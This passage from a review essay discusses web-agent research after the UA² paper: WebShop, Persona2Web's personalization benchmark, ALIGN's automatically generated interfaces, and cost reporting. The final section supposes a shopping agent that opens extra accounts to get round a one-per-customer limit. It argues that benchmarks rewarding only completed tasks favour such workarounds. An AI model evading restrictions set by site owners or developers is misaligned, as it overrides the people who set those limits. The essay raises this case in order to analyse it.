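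The reward is an imperfect measure of how good a purchase is. *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, a 2022 proposal for improving WebShop, criticized the original scoring rule as unfaithful to human judgment and designed a new one that recognizes synonyms and similar wording. The modified shop keeps the original rule, so a shopper may not notice a difference of a point or two.

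Yang and colleagues write in the abstract of the ICML version that their results "further prove the importance" of the three principles, which is too strong a claim. The experiment shows that these agents earned less reward when the shop added hidden preferences and reordered search results, and that repeated trials can be very expensive. It tests much less directly whether the principles are a good guide to design, because only one agent was designed around them and it beat plain ReAct by a small margin.

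The comparison on human intentions also omits the most relevant methods. The authors left those that their review lists under human intentions, including HLA and MemPrompt, to future work because adapting them to the shop and involving people would take a lot of effort. Their agent had the smallest intention gap in the main comparison, but none of the other four agents was designed to find out what the user wanted.

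## Reception and later work on the same three demands

### Few traces in later research

The UA² paper seems to have had little direct influence. Web searches found no later work that cites it, adopts its three-part scheme or reuses its modified WebShop. A full citation index may well list papers that these searches missed, but it seems unlikely that a sizeable line of research has grown out of the paper.

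*Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) addresses almost exactly the problem that UA² calls alignment with environmental dynamics. Three of its five authors, Kaiming Liu, Peng Li and Yang Liu, also co-wrote the UA² paper, in which Yang and colleagues thank the other two, Xuanyu Lei and Ziyue Wang, for comments on early drafts. Yet the current version of the 2025 paper doesn't cite the UA² paper, although it does cite another 2024 paper on agents led by Zonghan Yang. Its shopping tests use the original WebShop.

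Other researchers have since made demands much like those of UA², apparently without drawing on it. Their work can show whether the demands were sensible, but it isn't evidence of the paper's influence.

### Unstated intentions on real websites

None of the 19 benchmarks in the 2024 review required an agent to infer what its user wanted. Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) built *Persona2Web* to test this on 105 live websites. They compare it with nine earlier benchmarks, including the original WebShop but not the modified version.

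The test has 50 invented users, each with about 2,000 records of searches, page visits, purchases, bookings and reviews spread over a year. GPT-4o generated the records from a profile of each user. Only 3.56% of the records contain an explicit preference, so the agent usually has to infer preferences from patterns. Kim and colleagues also cancelled or changed about a tenth of the records to imitate the noise in real histories.

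Each task comes in three versions. In the clearest version of one task, the agent must find a female doctor near Southside Jacksonville on zocdoc.com. The next version leaves out the website. In the vaguest, the agent must find a doctor in "my usual area" who matches "my preferred provider gender", on "my preferred website".

The evidence is much harder to find here than in the modified WebShop, where one sentence states the user's lasting preference. But the test is easier in another way, because the agent can tell from even the vaguest request which details are missing. In the modified WebShop, a shopper who asks for a toner gives no hint that animal testing matters.

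Kim and colleagues score whether the agent worked out the right website and preferences and whether it carried out the task. A language model, GPT-5-mini, reads the agent's actions and reasoning and assigns the marks. The marks for website and preferences depend on both finding the relevant records and using them. A task counts as a success only if the agent gets full marks throughout.

The next table gives the success rates of two OpenAI models on the vaguest requests, with both models running in an agent program called Browser-Use. The written profile states the user's preferences outright.

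| What the agent could consult | o3 (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Browsing history, before starting | 10 | 13 |
| Browsing history, during the task | 13 | 13 |
| Written profile, before starting | 17 | 27 |
| Written profile, during the task | 15 | 25 |

An agent with no history can't earn the marks for finding the right records, so the scoring rule almost guarantees that it fails. The gap between the results with a history and with a profile is better evidence than these zeros. Both contain the same preferences, but GPT-4.1 succeeds about twice as often when it can read them directly in the profile.

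Inferring what the user wants is only part of the difficulty. The three best models averaged a success rate of 7.8% on the vaguest requests and only 23.8% on the clearest, which leave nothing to infer. An agent can identify the user's tastes correctly and then fail to operate the website. With Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, Browser-Use averaged 0.68 out of 1 on personalization but 0.20 on carrying out the task.

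The errors that Kim and colleagues describe also happen at different stages. One agent failed to infer that a user's favorite baseball team was the Baltimore Orioles, because the records mentioned the team several times but never called it a favorite. Another invented a preference for products rated four stars and up. A third learned that its user lived in Los Angeles but didn't set the location before searching. Better memory might fix the first error, but the third agent already had the information it needed.

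When the two agent programs in the test received vague requests without a history, AgentOccam filled the gaps with arbitrary choices and carried on, while Browser-Use asked the user for the missing details and stopped. Asking is surely better than guessing for a medical appointment, but both responses count as failures in Persona2Web because it has no user who can answer.

Live websites make the scores hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in March 2026, about three months after the original runs. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 13% to about 2%, even though its average marks for personalization and for carrying out the task both rose. Three repeated runs in March gave nearly identical results, so random variation is an unlikely cause. Average marks can rise while full marks become rarer, but a fall this large needs an explanation, and Kim and colleagues don't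 give one in their discussion. They describe the results as consistent over time, which is fair for most of the marks and for the ranking of the two models tested again, but not for the success rate.

The low scores also don't show what the best agents can do in late 2026, because all five models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. The method of varying how much the user leaves unsaid while keeping the task the same should last longer. The modified WebShop mixed requests of different kinds, so it couldn't separate the effect of vagueness from the difficulty of the products.

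Researchers have started to test phone agents on similar problems. Some also check whether an agent can suggest a routine task before the user asks for it, which was not part of the modified shop.

### Misalignment as a fault of the interface

Under UA², the agent must adapt to its environment. Liu and colleagues instead change the information the agent receives from the environment. They define agent-environment misalignment as a difference between the state an agent expects after an action and the state that follows, and they attribute much of it to the interface, meaning the descriptions and messages through which the agent perceives its surroundings.

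Liu and colleagues' main example comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. If the agent tries to examine a drawer without first walking to it, the simulator replies "Nothing happens." The agent may conclude that the drawer is empty. Other mistakes produce the same reply, so even a capable agent can't tell which one it made. In a preliminary experiment, they replaced this one reply with an instruction to go to the drawer first. The success rate of an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, rose from 13.4% to 31.3%.

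Their system, ALIGN, writes such corrections automatically. It produces a small program that sits between agent and environment and has two modules:

- InferRules runs at the start of a task and tells the agent about rules that the environment's own description omits, such as having to approach an object before opening it.
- WrapStep runs after every action and adds an explanation to the environment's reply, such as why a command failed.

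ALIGN uses language models to write these modules. An "Analyzer" reads records of failed tasks, guesses where the agent misunderstood the environment, and tests each guess by trying out actions. An "Optimizer" then writes and tests code to fix the problem. The agent attempts the training tasks again with the new interface, and its remaining failures go back to the Analyzer. When Liu and colleagues removed these tests, the success rate on ALFWorld rose to about 23% after one round, then fell to almost zero after two.

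They tested the finished interfaces with five agent designs, all running on Qwen2.5-7B. These are the averages, calculated from the published scores:

| Benchmark | Without ALIGN | With ALIGN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 11.64 | 57.31 | 45.67 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 16.21 | 26.28 | 10.07 |
| WebShop | 47.86 | 54.45 | 6.59 |
| M³ToolEval (use of software tools) | 9.72 | 16.11 | 6.39 |

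The figures for ALFWorld and M³ToolEval are success rates in percent, and the other two are average scores. Most of the gain on ALFWorld comes from WrapStep. Removing it lowered the success rate by 31.79 points on average, while removing InferRules lowered it by 6.72 points.

This help also benefited a stronger model, so the gains may not be due only to a small model's poor reasoning. GPT-4.1 went from 73.88% to 93.28% on ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues also checked all 312 messages in their interfaces to see whether they gave away the answers. They found 21 that described how to do a task instead of how the environment worked, none of them in ALFWorld or WebShop.

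These results complicate the idea that an agent should adapt to its environment. The agents in ALFWorld failed partly because the simulator did not report the reason for each failure, and a clearer message helped more than a more sophisticated agent design. A low benchmark score may therefore reflect the interface as much as the agent. The results are also useful to people building agents, because one ALIGN interface worked with several agent designs and models.

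ALIGN deals with only part of what UA² means by dynamics, however, because it leaves out change over time and chance. Liu and colleagues model the environment as a function

s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))

where s and a are again the state and the action, but T gives exactly one next state. Nothing in this formula is random, and T itself stays the same. ALIGN reveals hidden rules, which helps with hidden state, but a rule written down during training could be wrong by the time a live shop has changed its checkout page. The original WebShop, with its fixed search results, can't test this. The modified version would have been a somewhat better test, because its results change as the agent clicks.

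### Reporting cost beside the score

Yang and colleagues criticized benchmarks for leaving out what agents cost to run. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) made the same criticism a few months later, with stronger evidence. It found that on a programming benchmark, simple strategies such as trying again after a failure could match elaborate agents, including Reflexion and LATS, for much less money. It recommended plotting accuracy against cost to show which agents are both less accurate and more expensive than others. The group's later Holistic Agent Leaderboard follows this recommendation by listing each agent's running cost next to its accuracy.

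Commercial testers now publish similar figures. Artificial Analysis, for example, lists what each model costs to run beside its score on a general index of ability. Buyers can then decide whether a few extra points are worth the money, which they couldn't do with the benchmarks in the 2024 review.

The research on the other two demands is less consistent about cost. Persona2Web's five main measures don't include cost, even though an agent that searches 2,000 records before booking a doctor could be noticeably expensive. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, report that generating the ALFWorld interface cost about $9.40, or roughly a third of a cent per task across all the runs that reused it. With the interface, agents also needed only 43% as many model calls as before, because they wasted fewer steps on commands that couldn't work.

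In the 2024 experiment, the agents that explored the shop most thoroughly were also the most expensive, which suggested that adaptation and low cost conflict. ALIGN improved both at once, so the conflict may come from learning by trial and error on every new task. An agent that learns the rules once and keeps them can cost less to run on later tasks.

### Limits set by someone other than the user

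Some agent failures are hard to place under any of the three principles, such as when an agent works around a restriction instead of stopping. The restriction may come from a website's owner, the agent's developer or an employer, and the user may have no interest in it.

If a shop sells one discounted toner per customer and a shopper asks for three, an agent might open two extra accounts to get them. On a natural reading of the three principles, the agent would have done well, because it got the shopper what they asked for, correctly predicted that the shop would check accounts and not delivery addresses, and cost a few cents to run.

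Yang and colleagues could reply that human intentions include safety concerns, and that most shoppers wouldn't want their agent to cheat. That is probably true, but the agent would then have to follow the shop's rule only when its customer cares about it, and the rule exists mainly for customers who don't.

Environmental dynamics covers the rule only as a fact about how the shop responds, and an agent can use that fact to obey the rule or to get around it.

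A prohibition differs from the self-constraints in the paper, although both limit what an agent may do. The self-constraints are limits on money, time and battery, which an agent is free to use up to the maximum. A prohibition has no such allowance, so an agent violates it even if it opens a forbidden account in only one purchase out of ten.

In ALIGN's household example, the simulator does not let an agent examine a drawer from across the room, and the agent should find the missing step and try again. But when a website blocks an action because its owner has forbidden it, the agent should stop or ask. The two cases can look the same to the agent, and a benchmark that rewards only finished tasks will favor agents that treat every blocked action as a missing step.

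In the UA² paper, Yang and colleagues propose writing their principles into an agent's objectives with methods like Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles. One possible repair is to add a principle telling the agent to respect limits set by people other than its user. Yang and colleagues would then have to widen "human intentions" to include those people, and say whose intentions take priority when, for example, a shopper and a shop disagree.
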